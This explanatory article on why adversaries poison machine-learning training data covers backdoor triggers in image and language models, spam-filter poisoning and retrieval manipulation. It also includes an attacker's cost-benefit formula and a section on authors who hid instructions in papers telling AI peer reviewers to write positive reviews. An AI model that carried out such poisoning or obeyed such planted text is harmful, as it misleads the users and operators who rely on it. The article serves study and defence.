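# Why public reliance on machine-learning systems gives adversaries a reason to poison training data

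## What data poisoning is and who might want to do it

A machine-learning model learns from examples, called its training data. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or mislabelling these examples so that the finished model serves the poisoner's purpose.

Suppose an email provider's spam filter learns from its customers, who can report spam in their inbox and mark messages in their spam folder as legitimate. Without breaking into anything, a spammer can open accounts with the provider, send his own advertisements to them, and mark each one that lands in the spam folder as legitimate. If the provider trusts his reports without checking them, the filter will gradually learn to let his advertisements through.

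Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) describe how a Bayesian spam filter learns. The filter splits each message into tokens, mostly words, and counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It uses these counts to calculate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam, and combines these probabilities into one score for the whole message. A word like "refinance" becomes suspicious because users have marked messages containing it as spam, not because someone wrote a rule against it. The first round of counting is called training, and any later update is retraining, including the small update made each time a user corrects the filter.

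Suppose a spam filter has processed 100 messages containing "refinance", 90 of them spam, and scores the word by that share, 0.9. A spammer then gets another 100 messages containing the word labelled as legitimate. The share falls to 90 in 200, or 0.45, so the word now counts slightly in a message's favour. Real filters use more careful calculations, and larger models use far more complicated ones, but they too learn only from examples, so whoever supplies the examples has some influence over the result.

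An attacker's influence over a machine-learning system depends on whose examples it learns from. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues noted in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that some systems learn from a single user while others pool data from many users or organisations. If a spam filter is shared, a spammer can label messages from every account he controls, and those labels affect how everyone's mail is filtered. Google has reported attempts of this kind against Gmail. If the filter is personal, the spammer cannot label messages himself, but he can still influence its training through the spam he sends the owner. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages full of everyday words to POPFile, an open-source filter that Graham-Cumming wrote. The filter let them through, and the user correctly marked them as spam. POPFile then rejected a friendly note that it had previously accepted.

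### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Researchers usually divide poisoning by how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to change. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines it as manipulating a fraction of the training data to maximise the model's errors on ordinary inputs. A shorter overview, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell dogs from parrots. The attacker swaps the labels on some of the training pictures, and the classifier makes more mistakes about both animals. Simple label-swapping is a crude attack that requires control over a good deal of the data, and many mislabelled pictures may make the owner suspicious.

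Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on only a narrow set of inputs. The classifier still sorts nearly every dog and parrot correctly, but it labels the one dog the attacker cares about as a parrot. An owner who tests the model on a random batch of pictures will probably see nothing wrong.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, an attacker could put a yellow sticker on a small share of the training pictures and label those pictures "parrot". The trained model would classify clean pictures correctly but call anything with a yellow sticker a parrot. Cinà and colleagues describe how Gu and colleagues did this to a traffic-sign classifier, which then classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. In text, the trigger can be a particular word, sentence or writing style,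 according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs the model later receives, since somebody has to put the trigger in those inputs. Backdoor attacks suit a malware author, who writes the files that the detector will inspect. A company that wants a chatbot to praise its products to strangers would want targeted poisoning instead, because it doesn't control the questions those strangers type.

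### What poisoning is not

Evasion means crafting an input that fools a finished model, without touching its training data. For example, an attacker can print stickers designed to exploit an existing weakness in an ordinary, unpoisoned classifier, so that it misreads a stop sign. By contrast, the yellow sticker in Gu's experiment worked only because the training pictures had taught the model to respond to it.

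Retrieval manipulation is easier to confuse with poisoning. Many chatbots search the web or a collection of documents before they answer, and draw on what they find (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation). Someone who plants text where the chatbot will find it can change the answer without changing the trained model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work in which a very small number of entries planted in such a collection produced the output the attacker wanted at a high rate.

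Sources define poisoning differently. That same survey discusses planted entries as a form of poisoning and backdoors. The software-security foundation OWASP also uses the term broadly. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers a language model's pretraining (its first training, on very large text collections), its fine-tuning (later training on smaller, chosen data) and "embedding data", the numerical form into which a system converts text. NIST lists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach a model inside the material it reads, as a separate class from poisoning. A headline about a "poisoned" chatbot may therefore mean that someone altered what the model learned, or only that someone put up a web page that the chatbot read.

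The narrower sense is useful because the attacks differ in when they take effect and how long they last. An evasive input works as soon as the attacker presents it, and he may be able to repeat the trick until the operator notices. A planted page works once the chatbot's search finds it, and stops working when the page comes down or drops out of the search results. Meanwhile, it affects only the people whose questions call it up. Poison does nothing until the operator next trains the model. That may be the same afternoon for a spam filter but many months away for a large language model, and the attacker may never learn whether his text got in. But once the model has learned from the text, deleting the original doesn't remove the effect, which can last until the operator retrains on cleaner data. Since every user has the same model, anyone who supplies an affected input gets the affected output,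 so the attacker's reward may be very large, even though it is delayed and uncertain.

### From spam filters to "input spoofing"

Spam-filter developers met this problem early and connected it with popularity from the start. Graham-Cumming (2003), in *The Spammer's Compendium*, reported that POPFile had become very popular and that spammers "seem to have noticed". Later that year Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that Bayesian filters had become common enough that spammers were designing spam specifically to get past them. He said the tricks were not working and put his own filtering rate at over 99.7%. These are two filter developers' impressions, not measurements of spammers' motives, and the tricks they describe were mostly evasion rather than poisoning.

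Most of what people called "Bayesian poisoning" around 2004 was an attempt to slip messages past a spam filter without changing what the filter had learned. Graham-Cumming presented two such attacks on POPFile at the MIT Spam Conference that year, and later summarised them in a review of the evidence, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). Adding random words to a spam message hardly helped, since the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. The other attack used a hidden image to tell the sender whether a message had arrived, and a second filter that learned from the results which words got mail through. It worked, but only after 10,000 messages to a single user, and switching off remote images in email defeats it.

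His review also covers attempts to corrupt what a filter learns. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, as the filter began to throw away good mail. Graham-Cumming then tested his own attack on a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. He fed it junk spam, each message containing one made-up word, to dilute the weight of the real spam words. It took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or nearly 3,400 for each success.

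Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He observed that firms selling other types of filter tended to say that poisoning worked, while the makers of Bayesian filters tended to say that it did not. He had written a Bayesian filter himself, but his numbers can be checked, and they are useful evidence against the idea that any system which learns from outsiders is easy to corrupt. They come from small filters of twenty years ago, though, so we can learn little from them about how hard it is to poison a modern model.

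Barreno and colleagues gave the subject its first broad framework, also in 2006. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. They call an attack "causative" if it alters training by influencing the training data, and "exploratory" if it leaves training alone and probes the learner for things it will let through. They also classify attacks by how specific they are, which they treat as a matter of degree, and by what they damage. An integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many errors of every kind that the system becomes unusable, and the administrator may turn it off.

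Most later vocabulary comes from this scheme. NIST still begins by separating training-time from deployment-time attacks, and indiscriminate poisoning is close to what Barreno and colleagues call a causative availability attack. Backdoors fit the scheme less well because the attacker must act at both stages. The paper also contains an early warning that an adversary can keep influencing how a system changes if it never stops learning, and that the operator may find it hard to notice if the adversary works gradually. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. The Dalhousie tests seem to be an earlier example.

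*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes how a learning system can fail because other agents, human or machine, act on it or around it. In one failure mode, "input spoofing and filtering", the victim builds a model from public data about the world and uses it to choose its actions. An opponent who knows this can manufacture events for the victim to observe, which puts false evidence into the victim's training data. Manheim's examples include fake product reviews and traders who create a false impression of demand by posting orders they mean to cancel.

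Manheim adds that an opponent can poison data without access to the dataset, by acting in the world so that the victim collects misleading data. If the victim seeks the most informative data, the opponent can set up sources that look informative. The opponent can also hide true evidence instead of inventing false evidence, for instance by discouraging reviews from the customers most likely to be dissatisfied. The remaining reviews are all genuine, so checking them individually would not reveal the manipulation.

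### What adversaries want

An adversary here is anyone who tries to change a model against its operator's wishes. Adversaries vary widely, and their goals largely determine which kind of poisoning would be useful to them.

Some attackers want money. A seller would like a recommendation system to favour his goods, and the trader with the false orders would like other people's software to buy when he is selling. Both need the model to keep working and stay trusted, with one small bias in their favour.

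Other attackers want to get past a model that blocks them from something they want, such as a spam filter, a malware detector or a fraud check. Spammers have this motive as well as a financial one. These attackers often have a choice of methods, and if a disguised input will fool the finished model, they have little reason to go to the trouble of poisoning its training data.

Cinà and colleagues open their overview with a scenario in which the motive is to harm a competitor. A company floods people with spam that mentions the competitor's name, until their filters treat the name as a sign of spam and discard the competitor's real promotions. As in the POPFile test, the recipients themselves label the messages, and they label them honestly. A company might also be content with indiscriminate damage if the model is its competitor's own product.

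A government or party seeking political influence may want a chatbot to describe a war, a border or an election in its preferred terms. A slight bias across a great many conversations would be enough, so it does not need to control any particular answer. An organisation that already pays for propaganda can probably wait until the next training run for the poisoned data to take effect.

Other motives are protest and self-protection. An illustrator who objects to companies training image generators on her work might alter her pictures before posting them, so that a model learns the wrong things from them. She is an adversary only in the technical sense, and many people would say that the company wronged her first. The seller, the spammer, the competitor and the government gain when people or machines act on the model's output, and they generally gain more when more of them do. The illustrator,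 by contrast, has leverage because the company needs her pictures, whether or not anyone relies on the ones its model produces.

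## Why the attacker's gain grows with reliance on the model

A seller who wants a recommendation system to favour his goods has to poison its training data only once. If ten times as many shoppers then follow its recommendations, he can expect about ten times as many extra sales. The argument that reliance attracts poisoning depends mostly on the attacker's gain growing with use while the effort and money the attack takes stay mostly the same.

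A formula makes the argument easier to test. The one below is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the research literature.

expected net gain = R × s × v × p − C

R is the number of decisions that follow the model's output unchecked before someone removes the poison. The poison affects a share s of those decisions, and the attacker gains v from each affected decision. The attack works with probability p and costs the attacker C, which includes his expected punishment (the penalty multiplied by his chance of getting caught).

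Suppose a shoe seller wants to poison a shopping assistant's training data so that it favours his brand. The attack costs $2,000 and has a one in ten chance of working. If it works, it affects one in every 10,000 decisions that follow the assistant's output, and he earns $5 from each affected decision. These numbers are invented, and the real cost would depend on how he gets his data into the training set. On average, he earns $0.00005 for each decision that follows the assistant's output, so he needs 40 million of them to cover his costs. This number is the break-even reliance, and it equals C / (s × v × p), where C is the cost of the attack, s is the share of decisions affected, v is the gain from each affected decision, and p is the chance that the attack works. If people rely on the assistant for only a million decisions, the seller can expect to earn $50 and lose $1,950 overall. At a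 billion decisions, he can expect to earn $50,000, or $48,000 after costs.

These figures are averages, and each attack is a gamble. At a billion decisions, nine attempts in ten would lose the seller his $2,000 and the tenth would bring in $500,000. A small trader might not take that bet, but a government or a large company can afford several attempts.

### How reliance grows

R grows most obviously when more people use the model. But new users help the attacker only if some of them make the kind of decision he wants to influence. If the shopping assistant's next hundred million users all come for groceries, R rises but s falls, and the shoe seller is no better off. A spammer gains more from growth in an email service, because anyone with an account can receive his advertisements.

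Reliance also grows when people use a model for more important decisions, which raises v. Suppose a lender approves loans with a model, and a fraudster gains $5,000 from each loan it wrongly approves for him. If the other numbers stay the same, break-even reliance falls from 40 million decisions to 40,000. So a model that few people have heard of may be worth poisoning if each decision matters enough. The calculation depends on the attacker's gain, which can be very different from the victim's loss. A government, for example, may put a high value on changing people's opinions even if nobody makes money from it.

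Human checks reduce R if the reviewer would catch the poisoned output. Suppose a model makes a billion decisions and staff review 99% of them. An attacker with the shoe seller's numbers would lose $1,500, because only 10 million decisions go unchecked. If the staff come to trust the model and review only half, 500 million go unchecked and he can expect to gain $23,000, though neither the model nor the poison has changed. Reviewers can also cut an attack short by reporting odd outputs. They are less useful against a subtle bias, since someone who sees a single recommendation for a decent pair of shoes has no reason to reject it, and so the review doesn't reduce R.

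R also depends on how long the poisoned model stays in use. If shoppers follow the assistant in 10 million decisions a month, the shoe seller breaks even after four months. He loses $500 if the operator replaces the model with a clean one after three months, and gains $4,000 if the operator waits a year. Frequent retraining does not protect the model if the poison is still in the training data, because the new model will learn from it again. Retraining may even help an attacker whose first attempt failed, because each round gives him another chance.

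### Many products built on one dataset or model

So far the attacker has poisoned one model to influence one product. But developers often start from work that other people have shared. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how developers download public datasets instead of collecting their own. ImageNet, a popular dataset for image recognition, has over 14 million hand-labelled pictures. Developers also download models that others have pretrained at great expense, and fine-tune them for new tasks. Poison in a shared dataset or pretrained model may affect every product built on it.

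In the formula, R is then the total across all those products. Suppose 50 small companies build shopping assistants from one pretrained model, and shoppers rely on each assistant for 2 million decisions. The shoe seller would lose $1,900 by poisoning a single assistant. If he poisons the shared model instead, he reaches 100 million decisions for the same cost and can expect to gain $3,000. Yet each company might reasonably think itself too small to interest an attacker.

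This assumes that the poison survives when the companies train the model further on their own data, which may weaken or remove its effect. If it survives in only one assistant in five, the seller reaches 20 million decisions and loses $1,000. Lohn describes an experiment in which researchers planted triggers, including the letter pairs "cf" and "bb", in a pretrained language model. After the model had been trained further on new data, they could still use the triggers to control whether it classified a review as positive or negative.

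Criminals have already used shared resources this way in ordinary software. Event-Stream was a free code library with two million downloads a week. The volunteer who wrote it grew tired of maintaining it and handed it over to another volunteer, who changed the code to steal users' Bitcoin once it became part of a wallet program called CoPay. Nearly all the downloads were worthless to the thief, but the library was so popular that it reached the few users he wanted. All the real attacks in Lohn's brief are on software, and his examples of poisoned datasets and models are laboratory demonstrations. Together, they show that the motive and the opportunity exist, but not that anyone has made money by poisoning a shared dataset.

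### A prediction about Mac malware

Security researchers have spent much longer studying a similar question, whether malware writers prefer popular targets. For many years Macs had far less malware than Windows PCs, and a common explanation was that there were too few Macs to be worth attacking. O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when that would change.

He assumed that every Windows PC ran antivirus software that stopped 80% of attacks, that no Mac ran any, and that each computer was worth the same to an attacker. Let m be the Mac share of all computers, so that the Windows share is 1 − m. An attack on Macs can then reach m of all computers, and an attack on Windows gets through to 0.2(1 − m). Macs become the better target when

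m > 0.2(1 − m)

Adding 0.2m to both sides gives 1.2m > 0.2, so m must be greater than one sixth, or about 16.7%. This matches O'Donnell's figure of "1/6th of the market", which SecurityBrief UK quotes. It also matches the equation in an article on MacSurfer, which uses the non-Apple share instead and gives five sixths. The comparison is a special case of the payoff formula in which the two targets differ only in R and p.

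In April 2012, when Macs had about 11% of the market, a trojan called Flashback infected around 700,000 of them, according to Rik Farrow's *Musings* (2012). The attack came earlier than O'Donnell had expected, and in the MacSurfer article he attributed this to antivirus software having become better than he had assumed. Better protection on Windows makes Macs relatively more attractive, so they become worth attacking at a lower market share. If antivirus software stops a fraction d of attacks, that threshold is (1 − d)/(2 − d), which is about 11% when d is about 88%.

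That explanation is reasonable, but it can account for almost any date. The article cites a test from that March in which the worst antivirus product detected 93.1% of malware samples and the best detected 99.7%. The lower rate gives a threshold of about 6.5%, which Apple had passed years before. The higher rate gives 0.3%, which would have made Macs the better target for as long as antivirus software had been that good. O'Donnell acknowledged that he had simplified the model. For example, it leaves out the effort of switching, since an attacker used to Windows would have to learn to write for a new system. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* quotes a security researcher who thought this effort kept attacks on Macs rare, since there was no real market in ready-made tools for them.

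Even the 11% figure is uncertain. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) reported that Macs made up 9.7% of new computer sales at the end of 2010 but between 11.7% and 17.6% of visits to popular websites in the United States, Canada and several European countries. Measured by website visits, Macs had already reached O'Donnell's threshold in some countries a year before Flashback.

A single outbreak also doesn't show that attackers in general preferred Macs, and Farrow still described Windows users as the main target. Flashback infected Macs through a Java flaw that Apple left unpatched for 48 days after Oracle released a fix, so Apple's slowness may have mattered as much as its market share. The security company F-Secure made a similar argument about an earlier wave of Mac malware, which spread through Google's image search. It expected the wave to end once Google fixed the problem,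 even though as many people would still own Macs.

Later figures fit the idea that attackers follow users. MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015) reported that the security company Bit9 + Carbon Black had found 948 samples of Mac malware that year, compared with 180 in the previous five years combined. Apple's share was then nearing 17%, close to O'Donnell's figure. But this is one vendor's count, and more than half of the samples only forced people to look at advertisements. The Mac's history is decent evidence that popularity attracts attackers, but it gives little support for any exact threshold.

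### Popular systems may be better defended

The main objection is that popular systems tend to have better defences. An operator whose system makes a billion decisions has more to lose than one whose system makes a million, and usually has more money to spend on security. Take the shoe seller's attack at a billion decisions, and suppose that better defences cut his chance of success from 0.1 to 0.001. His expected earnings fall from $50,000 to $500, which doesn't cover his $2,000 in costs. The attack stops paying once p drops below 0.004. Good defences can also raise C by making the attack more laborious or more likely to get him caught.

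Greater reliance always raises the payoff from a successful attack, but it raises the attacker's expected earnings only if R × s × v grows by a larger factor than p shrinks. Whether defences improve fast enough to prevent this is an empirical question, which economists have mostly studied using malware.

Arce (2018), in *Malware and market share*, looks at a market with two competing platforms, such as Windows and Mac OS. Users prefer the platform that more people use, but they lose the benefit if hackers breach it. Hackers decide which of the two to attack. In equilibrium they do equally well from either, because the larger platform is harder to breach. Arce's working version (2016) sets out the algebra. Market share counts twice in a hacker's payoff, once as the proportion of users he can reach and once as the size of the network that his malware can exploit. If m is the first platform's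 share, a is the chance that an attack on it succeeds, and b is the same chance for its rival, then

m² × a = (1 − m)² × b

and so m/(1 − m) is the square root of b/a. A platform with three times as many users as its rival must be nine times less vulnerable.

Arce's own market figures make it hard to believe that a market leader's better defences exactly cancel out its popularity, though the objection would succeed completely if they did. In April 2016 Windows had about 91% of the PC market and Mac OS had 7.5%, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. For the equation to hold, an attack on Windows had to be nearly 150 times less likely to succeed than an attack on a Mac. The model gives a good reason why a market leader should keep improving its security, but it doesn't show that leaders improve it enough.

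The working version also repeats an example from O'Donnell that points the other way. Suppose Macs have 4% of the market and stop 80% of attacks, and Windows has 85% of the market. An attacker does better against Windows unless Windows stops more than 99% of attacks. So Windows could be much more secure than the Mac and still attract all of the malware.

In both of these models the platforms' security is fixed. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, lets platforms choose how strongly to defend themselves, while users choose a platform and hackers choose a target. He finds that a platform has reason to defend itself more as it gains users, if the threat is large enough to justify the cost. Stronger defences could deter hackers, but the larger number of users could also attract them. The abstract states that hackers target a platform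 more as its market share grows, regardless of its defences. In the model, however, they may target it more or less, depending on how much they stand to gain and how well the platforms defend themselves.

Arce uses other researchers' data to settle the question. He cites Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore, who found that websites were more likely to be compromised if they ran more popular content-management software, and several other studies that found hackers attack large firms more often than small ones. He reports finding no evidence to the contrary. The website study is more relevant because it compares products by popularity, as the argument about reliance does. The studies of firms are weaker evidence, since large firms may simply be more likely to notice and report attacks.

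He also points out that good security attracts users, who attract hackers, so a platform that improves its defences could end up with more attacks. Something similar could happen with a machine-learning model. If its operator shows that it is reliable, people have good reason to stop checking its output, and a successful attack becomes worth more to the attacker.

Companies may not spend more on security as more people depend on them. Galbreth and Shor (2010), in *The Impact of Malicious Agents on the Enterprise Software Industry*, modelled software companies that compete on price and security when attackers prefer popular products. Companies in close competition had less reason to invest in security than monopolies or niche suppliers, and some made more money when attackers were active. Fear of attack makes customers less likely to choose the most popular product, which reduces competition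 between suppliers.

These models all describe malware, and poisoning differs from it in ways that partly offset each other. A malware author can quickly see whether an attack has worked and try something else if it hasn't. Someone who poisons a large language model may wait months and never find out, which makes poisoning less attractive at any level of reliance. But a company that protects its own computers well may still train its models on public data it doesn't control, and the security of such shared resources may have little to do with how many people depend on them. Lohn's example is OpenSSL, a free encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained. When researchers announced a serious flaw in it in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. That flaw was an accident, but an attacker could look for a dataset with the same combination of heavy use and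 few maintainers.

### When a smaller system is the better target

Suppose the shoe seller can attack either of two shopping assistants. Shoppers rely on the large one for a billion decisions and on the small one for 50 million. The small one has poor defences, so he has a one in ten chance of success and can expect to gain $500 after costs. If the large one's defences cut his chance to one in a thousand, he can expect to lose $1,500 by attacking it, so he should choose the small one. Shoppers rely on the large assistant for 20 times as many decisions, so it is the better target unless its defences make success at least 20 times less likely. O'Donnell made the same comparison between Windows and Macs.

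Shoppers must also rely on the small assistant for enough decisions for the attack to cover its costs. With these numbers, an assistant they rely on for fewer than 40 million decisions isn't worth attacking, even if its defences are poor. Galbreth and Shor found the same with software, where an inferior product can survive because its market is too small to interest attackers. Some customers choose less popular products for this reason. One company's chief technology officer told Galbreth and Shor that his firm had abandoned a well-known package because "everything we get, an army of hackers and script-kiddies gets, too".

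The effort an attack takes can also depend on what the attacker has done before. Galbreth and Shor compare hackers to safe-crackers, who practise on the most popular safes because they can use the skill in more houses. If a poisoning method works on many models, an attacker who developed it against a large one can reuse it with little extra effort on small ones, including some that would not have justified developing it.

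Many attackers can't freely choose their target. A fraudster who wants a loan from a particular bank gains nothing by poisoning a more widely used model at another bank, and a company that wants to damage a competitor has to attack that competitor's product. For them, s or v is zero on every other system, however popular it is. O'Donnell admitted that his model left out such attacks, since it treated every computer as equally valuable. He gave the example of the control systems for Iran's centrifuges, which are worth far more to an attacker than a home PC.

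A small system's clean record is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. Galbreth and Shor quote researchers who found few vulnerabilities in the less popular web browsers and thought this was because few people had looked. One of those browsers, Firefox, grew from 3.5% of the market in June 2004 to about 23% in July 2009, and attacks on it increased as it became more popular. Attacks on a little-used model could increase in the same way, and its operator might not think to improve its defences until the model was already worth attacking.

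## What a public deployment tells an attacker, and how people respond to it

Unlike the shoe seller, a real attacker has to estimate what an attack would cost, how likely it is to work and how many decisions it would affect. Information the operator publishes often helps him do this. Companies announce the models they adopt. Public bodies describe the systems they want in tenders, the documents that invite suppliers to bid. Developers publish model cards, which explain what a model is for and how they trained and tested it, and some also publish the training data.

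An attacker can judge whether a model is worth attacking by the task it performs. If a lender announces that a model approves its loans, a fraudster knows that each affected decision could be worth thousands of dollars to him. He has little reason to attack a model that only sorts the lender's mail.

The shoe seller can work out from the data sources whether he can get anything into the training data. If the shopping assistant learns from product reviews on three named websites, he can concentrate on those three, which lowers his costs and improves his chances. If it learns only from a retailer's own sales records, he would have to buy many of his own shoes to influence it, and he may give up.

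An attacker who knows the retraining schedule knows when to act. Suppose moderators keep deleting his planted reviews, and replacing them costs him $100 a month. If the operator collects data once a year on an unknown date, he must pay $1,200 to keep the reviews up all year and be sure they are collected, but only $100 if he knows the month. He can also use the schedule to estimate roughly how long the poisoned model will stay in use.

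The attacker also wants to know whether the model learns from its users' ratings and corrections. If it does, he can send it false feedback directly, as the spammer did when he marked his own advertisements as legitimate.

### The Pentagon's chatbots

In December 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the War Department, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. The War Department (2025) said that the first model was Google's Gemini for Government, that civilians, contractors and military personnel would get access, and that the tools were certified for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Google put the number of people with access at more than 3 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth announces Google AI program to deliver on Trump's 'mandate'*. Axios' *U.S. military to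 use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) described the launch as apparently one of the first mass deployments of a commercial generative tool across the Pentagon.

An attacker could learn from this that there are very many users, but much less about what their decisions are worth to him. Officials mentioned research, formatting documents and analysing video among the uses. A planted falsehood would matter a good deal in some research and hardly at all in formatting. The department did not announce what data the model learned from or when Google would retrain it.

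It did disclose that the model uses retrieval and draws on Google Search, and presented this as a way to make answers more reliable. Retrieval may well reduce accidental errors, but an attacker who reads the disclosure also learns that he could try manipulating what the model retrieves instead of poisoning its training data.

ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that Google says it will not train its public models on what the department's staff type in. This mainly protects the department's information, but it also means that nobody can use the platform to feed false data into those models. However, Google also said that staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use", which suggests that anything false Gemini learned from the public web could reach the Pentagon, even if the poisoner had no access to a military network.

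The department later added versions of Grok and ChatGPT. The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, pointed out that users could now get a second and third opinion. This would help against poison in only one of the models, provided that people asked the others. It would help less if all three companies had trained on the same poisoned pages.

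None of this is evidence that anyone has tried to poison these models, but some people in military circles have considered such attacks from the attacker's side. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, urged the United States to covertly poison its adversaries' AI systems and described reliance on such systems as a source of critical vulnerabilities.

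### Companies that write for machines

People who aren't attackers also respond to a deployment. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether American companies write their annual and quarterly reports differently when they expect software to read them. Investors use such software to decide what to buy and sell. According to VentureBeat's *how machines are changing the way companies talk*, the researchers examined nearly 360,000 filings from 2003 to 2016. Over that period, machine downloads rose from about 360,000 a year to 165 million, and from 39% of all downloads to 78%.

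The researchers could not observe who read a filing, so they counted downloads from internet addresses that fetched filings in bulk. They also scored each filing's machine readability using five features that make it easier for software to process. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same title reports that when expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, machine readability was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability. The relationship with machine downloads is modest, and although the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, a company might have changed its reporting for some other reason around the time machine downloads of its filings began to rise.

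Their second test is more convincing. Analysts had long measured a document's tone by counting negative words from a general Harvard dictionary. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published word lists made for finance, and many trading algorithms adopted them. Companies that expected many machine readers then began to avoid words on the new negative list, but showed no similar change for words on the Harvard list. If their business had simply improved, they would probably have used fewer negative words from both lists.

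The published version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* adds a second event, the release of Google's language model BERT in 2018. It also finds that companies adjusted their language more if they needed outside finance, and so had more to gain, or if they faced less risk of being sued over what they wrote.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the model of Hardt and colleagues (2016), a person has features x, the facts about her that a scoring rule f takes into account. She can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and she chooses x′ to maximise

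f(x′) − c(x, x′)

If the rule either approves or refuses an applicant, and approval is worth $50 to her, she will spend up to $50 to get it. Applicants just below the cutoff will therefore change their features, but those far below it won't, because the change would cost them more than $50.

Many rules give a graded score instead. Suppose an app pays β dollars for each phone call a person makes in a week, and changing her number of calls from x to x′ costs her ½k(x′ − x)² dollars, where k measures how hard she finds it. The next call is worth making as long as it earns more than it costs, so she stops when β = k(x′ − x). This gives

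x′ = x + β/k

At 60 cents a call, someone with k = 0.1 makes six extra calls. If everyone had this k, the app's operator could subtract six from each total and lose no information. But k varies between people. Someone with k = 0.3 makes only two extra calls, so a high total may mean either that a person naturally makes many calls or that she finds it easy to make more.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders often judge applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so participants instead installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use and set them weekly challenges. Some challenges paid for one behaviour, such as making calls. The researchers used these to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change,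 and found that texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls easier than incoming ones.

Other challenges offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if, for example, the app predicted that the participant had a high income or was intelligent. The researchers told some participants only which trait the app was predicting. They showed others the formula and gave them a calculator to see how much each change in behaviour would earn.

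The later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports how far the payments typically missed what each participant should have received. With an ordinary machine-learning rule, the typical error was $3.78 when participants did not know the formula and $4.64 when they did, an increase of 23%. The researchers also built a rule that put less weight on behaviours that were easy to fake. When participants knew that rule's formula, the typical error was $4.13, which is 9.3% above the ordinary rule's error when its formula was secret. The 2020 version gives this last figure as about 8%.

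The ordinary rule was a weak predictor to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to such rules than of how well the rules work. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when participants did not know the formula, compared with 75.4% when they did, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to rely on. To fool the rule, participants apparently needed to know what it was based on, not just that a machine was assessing them.

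### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers have tried to influence machine readers of their papers, although no one had officially announced that a machine would read them. Many journals forbid peer reviewers to use language models, but enforcement is weak. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, cites an estimate that AI systems may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences.

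In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to language models in their papers, using white text or tiny type that human readers would miss. Lin searched for the known phrases and found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. Ten contained an instruction to write a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three had detailed instructions for the review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites. He regards 18 as a minimum, since authors could hide an instruction in the copy they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper.

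Some people defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules. Lin doesn't find this convincing, because an author who wanted to catch a reviewer could tell the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. The wording was also nearly identical in many of the papers, which suggests that authors copied it from one another, some perhaps with little thought.

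Such instructions are a form of prompt injection rather than poisoning, and the evidence that they work is mixed. Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user had asked the model for criticism. He does not report that any of the 18 papers received a better review because of its hidden text.

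The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence officially used AI reviewing at its large 2026 conference, giving every submitted paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI review contains no score, and humans still decide which papers to accept, which limits what an author could gain by manipulating the review.

### When gaming becomes poisoning

A person who games a model is usually trying to influence one decision about herself. Her altered record can also affect decisions about other people if the operator trains the next model on it.

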